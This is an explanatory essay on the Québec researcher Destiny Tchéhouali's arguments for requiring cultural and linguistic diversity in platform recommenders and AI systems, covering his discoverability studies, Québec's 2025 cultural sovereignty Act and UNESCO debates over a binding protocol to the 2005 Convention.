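# Destiny Tchéhouali on AI governance, the Francophonie and the Global South

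## Tchéhouali's work and the institutions he addresses

Destiny Tchéhouali is a professor of international communication at the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM), a French-language public university. He studies how digital technology affects culture, mostly in Africa and the French-speaking world, and advises governments and international organisations on the subject. He argues that neither the web nor AI systems will produce cultural and linguistic diversity on their own, so states must act together to require it. Most of the bodies to which he brings this argument have no power to compel anyone to act.

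### From the digital divide to AI

Tchéhouali is Beninese and Canadian. According to the Internet Society's *Destiny Tchéhouali*, he took his doctorate at the Université Toulouse Jean-Jaurès in the geography of the information society, which studies where networks reach and who gets to use them. His thesis dealt with international policies for narrowing the digital divide in Africa, according to ICANNWiki's *Destiny Tchéhouali*, a wiki entry that is less authoritative than the official biographies but fuller on his early career. From 2008 to 2013 he was a programme specialist at the World Digital Solidarity Agency in France. He then spent about a year at a Canadian telecommunications company, partly as a digital marketing adviser, before joining UQAM's Centre for the Study of Integration and Globalization as a postdoctoral researcher in 2014.

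His early publications were about Africa too. *Sociétés Africaines de l'Information* (Adegbite, Berte et al., 2012) collected research on French-speaking West Africa for a summit of African local governments in Dakar. Tchéhouali was one of its seventeen co-authors.

Culture seems to have become central to his work in Montréal. In 2014 and 2015 Michèle Rioux, who directed the centre he had just joined, led a study for two French ministries on how to apply UNESCO's treaty on cultural diversity in the digital era. By September 2017 the first research interest listed in his biography was the effects of digital technology on the "diversity of cultural expressions", the treaty's phrase. The biography appears in *1er Forum sur la Gouvernance de l'Internet au Québec* (2017), a programme from the Institut d'études internationales de Montréal (IEIM), at UQAM, for a one-day forum in Montréal.

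The same programme suggests that the AI part is recent. Discoverability, which means a work's online availability and its capacity to be found or recommended, especially to people who were not looking for it, had its own panel. AI shared the last panel of the day with e-commerce, blockchain and the internet of things. Still, the step from discoverability to AI was short, because anyone who works on discoverability already works on recommender systems, the software that selects and ranks what a platform shows each user, and many of those systems use machine learning.

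Tchéhouali became a professor at UQAM in June 2018. His later posts include the UNESCO Chair in Communication and Technologies for Development. A UNESCO chair is a university research and teaching unit that carries the organisation's name under an agreement with it. The holder works for the university, has no vote at UNESCO and does not speak for it. Magda Fusaro held this chair from 2007 until she became president of UQAM in 2018 (Orbicom, *Magda Fusaro named Vice President of the Canadian Commission for UNESCO*, 2025). Tchéhouali held it by March 2023, when he signed a letter as chairholder supporting a colleague's candidacy for president of the university (Tchehouali, *Lettre d'appui à la candidature de monsieur François Audet au rectorat*, 2023).

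He also works through two smaller organisations, as chairman of the scientific council of AFRIA, the Agence francophone pour l'intelligence artificielle, and as chairman of the board of the Internet Society's Québec chapter. Both roles appear in his fullest official biography, which the International Federation of Coalitions for Cultural Diversity (IFCCD), an alliance of cultural-sector groups, published for an event in February 2025. *The Francophone Agency for Artificial Intelligence (Afria)*, from aivancity, describes AFRIA as a foundation under Swiss law that advises public authorities, researchers and companies on AI in French-speaking countries, particularly in Africa. He joined the Internet Society, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, in 2011 and has led its Québec chapter since January 2017.

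### The Québec chair and Cultur'IA

Tchéhouali's newest post is the one closest to AI. In May 2024 the Québec government announced three research chairs connected with the French language. It gave one, on francophone AI and digital technology, to Tchéhouali and Jonathan Roberge, a specialist in digital culture at the Institut national de la recherche scientifique (INRS). The grant table in the Fonds de recherche du Québec's *Titulaires des Chaires du concours 2024-2025* lists a total of C$1,889,831 from April 2024 to March 2029. About C$400,000 of that is overhead for the universities, which leaves a little under C$300,000 a year for research. That will pay for postdoctoral researchers, conferences and studies of platforms, but not for training a large language model, which nobody involved has proposed.

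The Chaire IANF's *Offre de financement post-doctoral*, the chair's first call for a postdoctoral researcher, set out three areas of work:

- the scientific and technical ecosystem of AI in Québec
- social and cultural questions, from the growing hold of platforms to the discoverability of francophone content
- governance, regulation and the future of public policy

The Gouvernement du Québec's *Programme des Chaires de recherche du Québec* (2024) lists helping to shape public policy and proposing courses of action among the aims for all the chairs. On its page about the chair, INRS calls the ability to develop AI that reflects a distinct culture, language and institutions a matter of both digital and cultural sovereignty. Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to control the data, infrastructure and rules that its digital life depends on. Cultural sovereignty is its ability to set and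 apply its own cultural policy, including towards foreign platforms.

Tchéhouali sits on the scientific committee of the Observatoire de la langue française, a partner of the chair and a body of the Organisation internationale de la Francophonie (OIF). He has also consulted for the OIF, UNESCO and the European Commission. These ties are not improper, and they probably explain why he knows the procedures so well. But they make him a participant in the debates he writes about, with a stake in these institutions' importance.

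On 22 May 2025 the chair's team held Cultur'IA, which they billed as the first cultural forum on AI in the Francophonie. Nearly 80 people came, according to INRS's *A Promising First Cultural Forum on AI in the Francophonie* (2025). The panels covered recommendation algorithms, AI systems that reflect the languages and cultures of the French-speaking world, and the regulation of generative AI in cultural production. Tchéhouali told participants that researchers "cannot afford to remain mere spectators" of what AI offers cultural expression, and should think about its lasting effects on the cultures and languages of Québec and the Francophonie. He described the forum as a chance to compare responses to the risks AI raises for "the balance of our cultural models". His published remarks are general and mention no law or treaty.

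The specific demands came two days later from Marie-Julie Desrochers, secretary general of the IFCCD and head of the Canadian coalition of cultural groups, who reported on the forum to the culture ministers of the Francophonie at their meeting in Québec City. In *Allocution de la rapporteuse de la société civile*, Desrochers (2025) told them that legislation on discoverability was necessary because minority cultures cannot bargain on equal terms with a handful of dominant platforms. On generative AI, she asked for copyright law with no exception for text and data mining, the automated copying of works for analysis or training. She also wanted transparency rules that would let people find out which works had been used to train a system. One panellist had been more optimistic, saying that algorithms are not our enemies and that we can tame them.

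Desrochers then said that her two organisations and several others wanted an additional protocol to UNESCO's 2005 Convention on the diversity of cultural expressions. She said states should also consider quicker options, such as a declaration, because the matter was urgent. The legal difference between a protocol and a declaration recurs in nearly everything Tchéhouali has worked on.

### What UNESCO, the OIF and the IGF can decide

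UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, is based in Paris and has more than 190 member states. They meet every two years in a General Conference, where each state has one vote. Under UNESCO's constitution, the conference can adopt recommendations and conventions.

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence sets out what states should do, but does not legally require them to do it. A UNESCO recommendation needs a simple majority to pass. Governments must then submit the text to the competent national authorities within a year and report on what they did with it.

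A convention is a treaty that needs a two-thirds majority to be adopted and binds only the states that ratify it or join by an equivalent step. The General Conference adopted the 2005 Convention that October, and it came into force in March 2007, after thirty ratifications. The United States voted against it and never joined, which matters because most of the large platforms are American.

A protocol is a treaty added to an existing one, usually to create new duties or to cover something the first text left out. States that belong to the parent convention take on the protocol's duties only if they ratify it separately. The United States, for example, is a party to the 1992 climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, so Kyoto's emission targets never bound it. A protocol on digital culture could likewise bind only the keenest states. A declaration needs no ratification, so it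 avoids this problem, but it also creates no treaty duties.

"Binding" also means less than it seems to. If one party to the 2005 Convention thinks another has broken it, the two can negotiate, seek mediation and then go to conciliation, but a state may opt out of conciliation when it joins. The process doesn't end in a court ruling or a fine. The rules also don't apply directly to companies. A streaming service or an AI developer must follow the laws of the places where it does business, so a protocol would take effect through the laws that governments passed because of it, or felt safer passing once it existed. That effect could be large, but it depends on governments wanting to legislate.

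The OIF has less formal power and a narrower membership than UNESCO. It began in 1970 as an agency for cultural and technical cooperation and now brings together about 90 states and governments, some of them as observers. Québec and Canada have separate seats. Leaders meet at summits, normally every two years, and adopt declarations by consensus. These declarations carry only political weight, and the OIF cannot legislate for its members or regulate platforms.

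The OIF can fund programmes, bring ministers together and lobby in other forums. The culture ministers' conference of May 2025 is a typical example. The Québec government had proposed it the year before as a way to reach a common position on discoverability, and the ministers adopted a joint declaration, which the IFCCD (2025) welcomed. In June 2026 the OIF held a forum on using AI for the discoverability of francophone content (IFACCA, *Minister Françoise Remarck advocates for artificial intelligence to serve Francophone cultural sovereignty*, 2026). Desrochers credited the OIF's leadership with getting references to cultural and linguistic diversity into some of the international texts on AI, but added that these references remain superficial.

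The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is designed not to make decisions. The UN secretary-general has convened it every year since 2006, after a world summit failed to settle who should oversee the internet. Governments, companies, engineers and campaigners attend on an equal footing, but they don't vote or negotiate treaties. They go to float ideas and find allies before negotiations start elsewhere. In June 2025 Tchéhouali joined an OIF session there by video from Montréal, with Chad's telecommunications minister, France's ambassador for digital affairs and an official of the UN Economic Commission for Africa. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #37 Digital and AI Regulation in La Francophonie* (2025) records that the session ended with a plan to continue the discussion in Geneva the following month and draft recommendations on data governance.

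Much of that session was about the Global South, a loose term for the poorer and mostly formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. No treaty defines it, and people disagree about whether it includes China. In Tchéhouali's work it mainly means African states, especially French-speaking ones. The Francophonie and the Global South overlap only partly. France, Belgium, Switzerland and Canada are rich OIF members, while Nigeria and Kenya are in the Global South but conduct their official business largely in English.

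The mismatch has practical consequences. Chad's minister, Boukar Michel, complained at the session that voice recognition works much better in English than in French or African languages. He is right to object, but French has an enormous stock of digital text and recorded speech, while many African languages are low-resource languages, with little of either available for training AI models. A rule obliging platforms to recommend more francophone music might help a singer in Montréal a good deal. Speakers of Chad's smaller languages would need recordings, texts and paid engineers before such a rule could help them.

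### Which words are his

The sources for Tchéhouali's views vary widely in quality. Articles and slides under his name alone are the best evidence, although slides leave out the reasoning between one point and the next. Direct quotations, like those INRS published from Cultur'IA, are nearly as good, though the forum was a French-speaking event and INRS's account is in English. Sometimes only the title of a talk is available. The programme published by IEIM (2026) for a study day at UQAM on 20 March 2026 lists him as speaking on better regulation of AI, with international cooperation as a "lever" on questions of cultural and digital sovereignty. It shows his theme and that he still held both chairs, but it does not include his argument.

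Session reports by third parties need more care. Digital Watch's English account of the IGF session, apparently machine-written, calls Tchéhouali "she", while the official biographies use "he". The transcript below it renders the East India Company as the "North Indian Company". It is usable for the gist of a speaker's argument but a poor basis for claims that depend on a single word.

Collective texts are the hardest to attribute to Tchéhouali. He was one of 18 members of the Reflection Group, which advised UNESCO on applying the 2005 Convention to the digital environment, and he also sat on the GTEN, the OIF's executive working group on digital action, which reported in September 2023. It is reasonable to suppose that he found the conclusions acceptable, but membership does not show that he wrote any particular sentence, and groups of that size usually settle on wording that no single member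 would have chosen. The chair's publications are joint work with Roberge, and all the quotations in *Jonathan Roberge to Head Research Chair in French-language AI and Digital Technologies* (Madoyan, 2024) are Roberge's. The demands Desrochers took to the ministers are even less directly Tchéhouali's. They came out of a forum he helped to organise, and she presented the demand concerning the protocol as the position of her own coalitions and their allies.

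## Why he wants cultural and linguistic diversity required of AI systems

Tchéhouali's case for regulating AI grew out of an older complaint that French-language films and songs can be online and still reach almost nobody. He calls this a lack of discoverability.

### What counts as discoverable

Under his definition of discoverability, a work must be online and able to reach people who were not looking for it. He credits the definition to a joint mission of France and Québec in BAnQ's *Accroître le potentiel de découvrabilité des contenus culturels francophones diversifiés en ligne*, a set of his slides from March 2024 (BAnQ is Québec's national library and archives). The mission's full wording adds that the work must be able to stand out among many others. Its 2020 report is on Vie publique, a French government information site.

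A Beninese film is available if a streaming service carries it, and search works if typing the title brings it up. The film is discoverable only if it also has a reasonable chance of reaching people who have never heard of it, which usually means that the service puts it on their screens. In the slides, Tchéhouali contrasts discoverability with findability, the information architect Peter Morville's term for how well a website helps users find what they are looking for. He considers the findability approach generic and simplistic.

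The French culture ministry's *Les actions en faveur de la découvrabilité des contenus culturels francophones* uses "discoverability" in a slightly different sense, as what secures exposure and access to cultural works "in all their diversity". This summary applies to the full range of works, whereas the mission's definition applies to one work at a time. The difference matters for policy because a service could make a dozen French-language hits very discoverable without making anything else in French easier to find.

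At the IGF in June 2025, Tchéhouali emphasized recommendation most. He asked how likely he was to come across a francophone work he didn't already know existed. That would make discoverability a probability, which one could in principle measure, though he gave no figure.

### The 2020 study for the OIF

The fullest evidence for his argument is a study he wrote with Christian Agbobli, a fellow communication professor at UQAM. The OIF's French-language observatory published the study, which covers television and video, cinema and music, according to *Access and Discoverability of Francophone Cultural and Linguistic Diversity* (2021), a notice from En Piste, Québec's circus-arts association. The OIF then commissioned a consultancy, Post Advisors, to do preparatory work for its digital strategy. The firm's report, *Les industries culturelles et créatives dans le monde à l'heure du numérique*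 (2021), uses the study's three parameters and repeats its main results.

The parameters are *repérabilité*, *prédictibilité* and *recommandabilité*. *Repérabilité* is how easily someone can locate a work, which is close to Morville's findability. *Prédictibilité* seems to mean how well a system can guess from its data that a particular person would like the work. *Recommandabilité* is whether the system then recommends it. If a song has forty plays and no language tag, the software has very little data to predict from and probably won't recommend it, however good it is.

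Tchéhouali and Agbobli surveyed 231 people of 20 nationalities and examined a sample of 1,333 artists recommended by music platforms. The platforms tended to favour hits, mostly English and American ones, whatever the user asked for. When a user of Deezer, a French streaming service, stated a preference for francophone artists, only 10% of the artists it recommended were francophone. According to Post Advisors, the study also reported that 60% of viewing on Netflix results from the platform's recommendations.

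The Deezer result is the most telling of these, because the user had asked for francophone music and mostly got something else. But the result is at least six years old, and it comes from a newly created profile with almost no listening history for the software to use. The number of artists recommended, 1,333, also matters less in a test like this than the number of different accounts that received the recommendations. The 231 people were spread over 20 nationalities, an average of fewer than 12 each, which is too few to say much about how francophones in Senegal differ from those in Belgium.

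Music and film also seem to have different problems. Post Advisors found that 97% of the francophone winners of two Radio France Internationale music prizes were on YouTube, against fewer than 2% of the films that the Francophonie's image fund supported from 2014 to 2019. Producers have good reasons not to put a feature film on YouTube for free, so the second figure exaggerates the gap. Still, a better recommender can't help a film that the service doesn't carry.

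### From recommenders to AI models

In his slides, Tchéhouali describes how a recommender selects and ranks the available works, identifies trends, recommends what is most likely to please the greatest number, and uses earlier results to make its next predictions. Because of that last step, a work that starts with few plays gets fewer chances to gain more. He concludes that users' attention goes to a small number of star products, and that what people consume is much less diverse than what is on offer. The feedback loop is a real mechanism, though some of his account is polemical, such as his description of culture as colonised by "digital barbarians".

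His account leaves out personalisation. Most large platforms try to predict what each user will like, so someone who plays Québec folk music every day will get more of it. But personalisation does much less for the person in the definition, who wasn't looking for it.

His first statement at the IGF extended the argument to the whole web. In the Digital Watch transcript some of the moderator's words run into his, but the substance of this passage is clearly his own. French, he said, is still the fourth language of the internet, with about 6% of content against about 30% for English, and the web does "not spontaneously generate diversity". He then made three demands:

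- francophone countries should agree on criteria for what counts as diverse francophone content, including content in the other languages of the Francophonie
- governments should decide what proportion of national content they want platforms to put forward on their territory
- platforms should reduce the linguistic and technological bias in their automated recommendations

Later in the session, he said that developers often train models mainly on English text and so take too little account of low-resource languages. He gave the example of machine translation, where performance varies across languages.

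Put as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. French and its partner languages, such as Wolof in Senegal or Fon in Benin, are a small share of what is online.
2. Recommenders favour what is already popular, which is mostly in other languages.
3. Models trained mostly on English serve low-resource languages worse.
4. Companies will not correct any of this unless someone makes them.

Tchéhouali concludes that public authorities therefore have to set rules, but he argues for this step less than for the others. In the slides, he supports it with a long quotation from Lawrence Lessig's January 2000 essay on code as law, in which Lessig argues that software already regulates what people can see and do online. If that is right, a public rule on recommendations would not intrude on a neutral space, since the platform's engineers have already set rules there, but it doesn't follow that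 the government's rules would be better.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a streaming service has 1,000 titles, 60 of them in French, and each French title draws half as many plays as each of the others. If the service allocates home screen slots in proportion to plays, the French titles, which are 6% of the catalogue, get 30/970 of the slots, or about 3.1%.

What happens next depends on why French titles drew half as many plays per slot as other titles. Suppose viewers choose a French title half as often as another one when offered both. Then 3.1% of the slots produces about 1.6% of the plays, and the French share of slots falls to 1.6% in the next round and 0.8% in the one after, without anyone at the company deciding to show fewer French films.

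Now suppose the government sets a 10% minimum. It could apply the minimum to the catalogue, in which case the service would need to add 45 French titles, or to the slots on the screen. If viewers keep the same habits, the results are quite different:

| Rule | French share of slots | French share of plays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| 10% of the catalogue | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| 10% of the slots | 10% | 5.3% |

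A minimum for slots has about twice the effect of the same minimum for the catalogue, and takes only about 7% of the other titles' slots. Yet even with the slot minimum, French titles' share of plays is little more than half the minimum. If they had drawn fewer plays only because the service rarely showed them, viewers would pick them as readily as anything else, and they would get the full 10% of plays. The value of a quota therefore depends largely on whether low demand comes from taste or from lack of exposure, and a platform's play counts alone aren't enough to tell which.

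The service could also meet the quota by filling its ten slots in every hundred with the same ten French comedies, which would make the other 50 French titles no more visible.

### How well the premises hold up

French makes up a small share of the web by any count, but estimates of that share vary. Post Advisors cite 2018 figures from W3Techs, a firm that surveys web technology, that put French at 2.7% of the ten million most visited sites and English at 59.5%. That is a ratio of English to French of 22 to 1, compared with 5 to 1 in Tchéhouali's figures. Part of the difference comes from what is counted, since a tally of websites gives a one-page site the same weight as a newspaper archive. Daniel Pimienta, who has studied languages online since the 1990s, argues that such tallies overstate English because they miss the other languages of multilingual sites. He estimates shares indirectly,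 partly from how many speakers of each language are online.

Whether French looks under-represented online depends on which count is used. French-speakers number well over 300 million, or 4 to 5% of humanity. If French has 6% of online content, its share is slightly larger than its share of people, and only the W3Techs figure makes it look under-represented. Tchéhouali used the 6% figure, which is less helpful to his case. Neither count covers the songs and films in streaming catalogues, which he cares about most. The shortage is far worse in the partner languages. Mactar Seck of the UN Economic Commission for Africa told the same session that French-speaking countries have more than 1,000 languages, about 250 of them in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

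Many recommenders do seem to favour what is already popular, but people also find songs in other ways. In *Accessibilité et découvrabilité des contenus culturels francophones* (Tchehouali and Agbobli 2020), the companion volume to their study, Romuald Jamet reports from interviews that discovering Québec music is deeply social. The more people find music through each other, the less any rule for algorithms can achieve. In the same volume, Louis Wiart and Olivier Thuillas studied 30 alternative platforms in France and Belgium and found that they generally took more care to promote lesser-known artists. The bias towards hits is therefore a design choice. This helps Tchéhouali's argument, since a regulator can ask for a different design, but it also suggests that governments could support other platforms instead.

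He offered no test results for AI models at the IGF. The mechanism he describes is plausible for languages like Fon, but much less so for French, which the leading models of 2026 write fluently. A useful test would give the same model the same tasks in English, French, Wolof and Fon, and have native speakers mark the answers. It would have to be repeated for each new generation of models because results go out of date within months.

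A model can also be fluent in French but have a narrow cultural range. It might answer in faultless French and recommend five American films. Better French scores won't fix that, so Tchéhouali's points about translation and discoverability need different remedies.

Henri Verdier, the French digital ambassador, agreed about discoverability but replied that supply and access were also problems and that the three were linked, according to the Digital Watch transcript. He said that more people online would mean more requests in French, then more content in French, and that works would become easier to find. He cited a French law that requires Netflix to invest in French film production, as television channels already had to, and said that everyone was fine with it, including Netflix.

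Verdier seems right about this, at least for Africa. Post Advisors put internet use there at 34% of the population in 2020, and noted that video uses a lot of expensive mobile data. A home-screen quota doesn't help people who can't afford to get online. Tchéhouali didn't deny this, and had himself linked discoverability to inclusion, but his three demands concern what platforms do with existing works.

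### Québec's discoverability law

Québec has now passed a law close to what he asked for. The government introduced the bill on 21 May 2025, the day before the Cultur'IA forum, and the legislature passed it that December. *An Act to affirm the cultural sovereignty of Québec* (Québec Official Publisher, 2025) adds a right to the discoverability of original French-language cultural content to Québec's human rights charter, although only "to the extent and according to the standards provided for by law". It also creates a separate law for platforms that offer video, music or other audio, and for makers of televisions and connected devices. Its definition of discoverability is nearly the same as the Franco-Québec mission's, but adds that people must be able to find the content "easily".

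The Act lets the government set by regulation what counts as original French-language content, how much of it platforms must offer, and how they must recommend, promote or display it. Those powers match Tchéhouali's three demands fairly well and allow both kinds of quota in the worked example, but this does not show that he influenced the drafting.

The quota has not yet been set. The Act takes effect on dates that the government chooses, and in January 2026 the law firm Fasken (2026) noted that the government still had to set up the enforcement office and write the regulations. In September, the Parti Québécois, then campaigning in the provincial election, said it would negotiate with Netflix, Spotify and others towards a quota of about 30%. Plante (2026), in *Le PQ viserait à imposer 30 % de contenu francophone aux grandes plateformes*, reports that the party's leader took the number from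 the European Union's rule for European content and mentioned meetings and negotiations but not penalties.

The comparison with Europe makes the proposal look better than it should. European content can come from any of dozens of countries and be in any language. According to Post Advisors, it already made up 26% of what video-on-demand services in the EU offered in 2018, so reaching 30% was a modest step. Reaching 30% in French could be a very large step for an international service.

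A company that defies an order from the minister risks a fine of C$30,000 to C$300,000. Each day counts as a separate offence, so although a single fine is trivial for Netflix, a year of defiance could in theory cost more than C$100 million. A platform can also negotiate substitute measures with the minister for up to four years, if they serve the Act's aims at least as well. Any money from these agreements goes towards producing French-language online content and making it discoverable, which would address part of Verdier's point about supply.

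The Act could also improve the evidence, because platforms must give the minister the data he requests on the presence, discoverability and consumption of content. Tchéhouali and Agbobli had to work from outside the platforms. The minister must publish a report at least every three years, but the public has no right to see the underlying documents, so independent researchers may not be able to check the conclusions.

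The law does very little for Wolof or Fon. Its quotas can cover original French-language works from any country, so a platform might meet them with films from Paris. They can also cover works "available in a French version", so a Wolof film dubbed into French might qualify, but so might any dubbed Hollywood film. Tchéhouali wanted broader criteria that included the different languages of the Francophonie. A French rule would help some works, such as the podcasts in French and Mooré that Chad's telecommunications minister said young people in Burkina Faso were making. But a singer who works only in Fon would gain nothing and could lose a few slots to French titles.

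The Act is harder to apply to chatbots because, although its preamble mentions AI, its main duties are written for services with a catalogue and a screen. The government can extend the law to other services that give access to online cultural content, which might include a chatbot that people ask what to watch. Smart speakers raised a similar difficulty years ago because, as Post Advisors point out, a listener who doesn't name a music service gets whichever one is the default. A single answer can't satisfy a quota, so a regulator would have to measure across many requests. An inspector could put several hundred ordinary requests to a chatbot and count how many of the suggested titles were in French.

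That method fails when the chatbot doesn't list any works. If a student in Cotonou asks for a bedtime story or a short history of West African cinema, the model writes one, and the text contains no works that an inspector could count towards 10% or 30%. A rule for that case would have to cover what the developer trained the model on and how it tested the answers, and Québec's Act has no provisions on either.

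## UNESCO's AI ethics Recommendation and the case for binding rules on culture

Paragraph 66 of UNESCO's Recommendation asks states to make sure that the datasets used to train AI systems do not foster cultural inequalities, and to pay particular attention to regions where data is scarce. That would apply to the bedtime story in Cotonou as well as to a list of films. But the Recommendation is voluntary. For a decade Tchéhouali has also worked on UNESCO's 2005 Convention, a treaty that its supporters now want to extend with duties on digital platforms and AI.

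### What the Recommendation asks of states

UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* on 23 November 2021. The text, published in 2022, sets out four values, ten principles and recommended actions for governments in eleven policy areas.

One of the Recommendation's values is diversity and inclusiveness, which covers much more than culture. The Recommendation says everyone should be able to take an active part in AI, whatever their language, ethnic origin or economic condition. AI should not narrow the range of people's beliefs, expressions or ways of life, and using it should remain optional. Countries should also work together to overcome the lack of infrastructure, skills and laws in poorer countries, and never exploit these gaps.

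The Recommendation's policy area on culture encourages states to use AI to preserve heritage, including endangered languages, and to examine whether automated translation and voice assistants could push some languages and dialects out of use. It also calls on states to train artists to judge AI tools, guard against concentration in the cultural market, and assess how AI affects the owners of works that developers use to train it.

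Paragraph 98 comes closest to what Tchéhouali has asked for. Under it, states should engage technology companies to promote a diverse supply of cultural works, and especially to make recommendation algorithms improve the "visibility and discoverability of local content". It sets no minimum share and leaves "local" undefined, so a government could respond by passing a quota law like Québec's or by holding a single meeting with a company such as Netflix. The word "local" does help smaller languages, though, since a song in Fon is local content in Benin.

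The IFCCD complains in *Éléments d'analyse relatifs à une enquête sur les options juridiques* (2025), a brief for UNESCO issued under the federation's French initials, FICDC, that the Recommendation mentions the diversity of cultural expressions only in passing and promotes AI as much as it warns against it. The IFCCD campaigns for a protocol, so it has a reason to look for gaps, but it has a point on copyright, because paragraph 99 calls for research and assessment without calling on developers to ask permission or pay.

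UNESCO promised a readiness assessment to help interested states judge how prepared they are to apply the Recommendation. It covers areas including a country's laws, infrastructure, education, economy and culture, and a state can repeat it as conditions change. Benin might find, for example, that it has a data protection law but hardly any recorded speech in Fon that developers could use. A separate ethical impact assessment examines a particular AI system. The Recommendation sets no pass mark or penalty for either assessment, and a state could complete a readiness assessment without anyone measuring what recommender systems show its citizens.

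No other state can bring a claim against a government that ignores paragraph 98, and a musician can't use it to make a platform do anything. It is useful mostly to governments that already want a law, because a culture minister can cite it to colleagues as something UNESCO's members agreed on. FICDC values it for this reason, and notes that the General Conference adopted the Recommendation unanimously and that the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, refers to it.

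### From guidelines to a protocol

The 2005 Convention recognises a state's right to protect and promote the diversity of cultural expressions on its territory, but its text never uses the word "digital". *Pour une culture en réseaux diversifiée* (Rioux, Deblock et al., 2015), the study for two French ministries that Tchéhouali wrote with five others, examined how to apply the Convention online.

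In *La Convention sur la protection et la promotion de la diversité*, Rioux and Tchéhouali (2016) summarised the study's findings as five challenges: works lose their physical form, artists can bypass the old intermediaries, the boundaries between sectors blur, audiences stop following schedules, and services reach countries where they have no premises. Copies of the study went to embassies in the Convention's member countries and to delegations at UNESCO, so it served as lobbying material as well as research.

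In their 2016 paper, Rioux and Tchéhouali argue that the Convention is technologically neutral, so a state's right to adopt cultural policies already applies online. They call for a single operational guideline on digital matters that would apply to all the Convention's articles, not for a protocol, and they describe this guideline as an incentive. Operational guidelines explain how to apply a treaty's articles, and the parties approve them without a new round of ratifications. Twelve articles already had guidelines, which contained scattered references to technology.

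Their detailed proposals are mild too:

- States would set up interministerial committees to connect cultural policy with other policies that affect the cultural industries, and would measure the effects of digital technology and trade on culture.
- Companies would write the Convention's aims into their codes of conduct, and states would regulate or guide corporate social responsibility.
- UNESCO would track national policies, give technical assistance, and either certify companies that respected the Convention or work its aims into the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for businesses.

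Much of this depends on goodwill, and it includes no quotas. The call for more cooperation was backed by an online questionnaire from late 2014, which 147 people answered, 56% of them from developing countries. Some 43% thought international bodies cooperated weakly on applying the Convention in the digital era, and 26% didn't know. The questionnaire is weak evidence of a general demand because it targeted people in the cultural and digital sectors, many of whom presumably wanted more to happen.

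The article also reports the objections of reluctant states, which said that the technology changed too fast and that UNESCO had less standing on digital matters than the UN's telecommunications and intellectual property agencies. Developing countries suspected that the exercise would serve only rich countries' interests. At a meeting in December 2013, some of their delegations had said that building cultural policies at home came first.

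The parties nevertheless agreed unanimously in June 2015 to draft guidelines, and in 2017 they approved UNESCO's *Operational Guidelines on the Implementation of the Convention in the Digital Environment*. Under paragraph 16, states' measures should strive to ensure the discoverability of national and local content. This was roughly the instrument Rioux and Tchéhouali had argued for. In a later review of how states were applying the guidelines, however, UNESCO had national roadmaps from only three countries, Canada, Germany and South Korea.

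In June 2023 the parties backed the creation of the Reflection Group. According to IFCCD's *10th Session of the Conference of Parties to the Convention* (2025), its 18 experts had to examine linguistic diversity, the discoverability of national and local content, platform transparency, and AI's effects on the cultural industries. They met first in Québec City in May 2024 and then in France, and UNESCO published their recommendations that December.

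The eleven recommendations are grouped under normative action, information sharing, advocacy and capacity building. Recommendation 1 is for an additional protocol to the Convention for the digital environment. The experts thought it necessary to "complement, strengthen and enrich" the Convention, especially because of AI (quoted in IFCCD 2025). Under Recommendation 11, UNESCO should strengthen its own work on AI and culture and bring it into line with the 2021 Recommendation, according to IFCCD's *18th Session of the Intergovernmental Committee* (2025).

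This collective text goes well beyond the 2016 article. Tchéhouali helped present it at UNESCO in February 2025, at an event his chair supported. He did so alongside Lilian Hanania, a lawyer and fellow member of the Group whom the 2015 study had thanked for her help. His part in the event shows that he was willing to explain the Group's conclusions in public, but not when or why he came to favour a treaty, or how strongly he favours one.

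### What the parties have decided

Two bodies run the Convention. The Conference of Parties, in which every party has a seat, takes the main decisions. The Intergovernmental Committee, a smaller group of elected states, works under the Conference's authority and prepares its decisions.

When the Committee took up the Group's report in February 2025, it adopted recommendations 2 to 11 but left out the protocol, according to the *Review of the Coalition’s participation in the 2025 Intergovernmental Committee* (2025) by the CDCE, the Canadian coalition that Desrochers heads. The protocol was the part of the report that would have created new duties for states.

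After the full Conference met in June 2025, the IFCCD announced that the 158 parties had committed to continuing efforts towards a binding protocol. The resolution seems to have been more cautious. The IFCCD later described it as instructing UNESCO's secretariat to keep analysing a protocol "and other legal options" and to bring a preliminary study to the Committee in February 2026. The parties also decided to revise the 2017 guidelines. The expected date for adopting a protocol had meanwhile slipped from 2027 to 2029.

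That autumn the secretariat ran a survey on the options. FICDC lists the seven that the Conference had examined and sorts them into binding and non-binding:

| Option | Binding? | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Revised operational guidelines | No | Update the 2017 text |
| General declaration | No | State common principles |
| Action plan | No | Set out tasks |
| UNESCO recommendation | No | Create a text with the same status as the 2021 one on AI |
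| Amendments | Yes | Change the Convention itself |
| Interpretative declaration | Yes | Settle how the parties read the existing words |
| Additional protocol | Yes | Add duties for the states that ratify it |

An amendment to the Convention takes effect only after two-thirds of the parties ratify it, which now means more than 100 governments. The drafters of a protocol can choose a lower threshold.

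In February 2026 the Committee changed course and agreed to recommend that the Conference adopt an additional protocol, according to IFCCD (2026). CDCE (2026) reports near-unanimous support in the discussions, including from Canada and Québec. Both organisations had campaigned for this result, and the support came at a meeting of the Committee, which is smaller than the Conference. The Conference next meets in 2027.

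The recommendation also settled more about the form than the content. On 24 July 2026 a French senator, Catherine Morin-Desailly, tabled a draft resolution asking her government to press, through the EU, for negotiations on a protocol at UNESCO, which suggests that there was no agreed text by then. Morin-Desailly (2026), in *Proposition de résolution européenne visant à encourager l’élaboration d’un protocole additionnel*, proposes five headings for it:

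- transparency about recommendation systems
- access to local, national and culturally diverse works
- fair pay for creators and rights holders
- support for human and independent production
- the full application of cultural policies online

The Committee postponed the revision of the guidelines until autumn 2026 after the IFCCD and others objected to the draft. The federation opposed its recognition of a "right to use AI" in the name of artistic freedom and wanted stronger copyright protection. A treaty will probably be harder to agree on, since parties and campaigners have struggled to agree even on non-binding guidelines.

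### Whether a protocol would help

The Convention already recognises states' right to regulate, and Québec and the European Union have legislated without a protocol. A protocol could turn that right into a duty for the states that ratified it, and could lead them to make the same demands of platforms.

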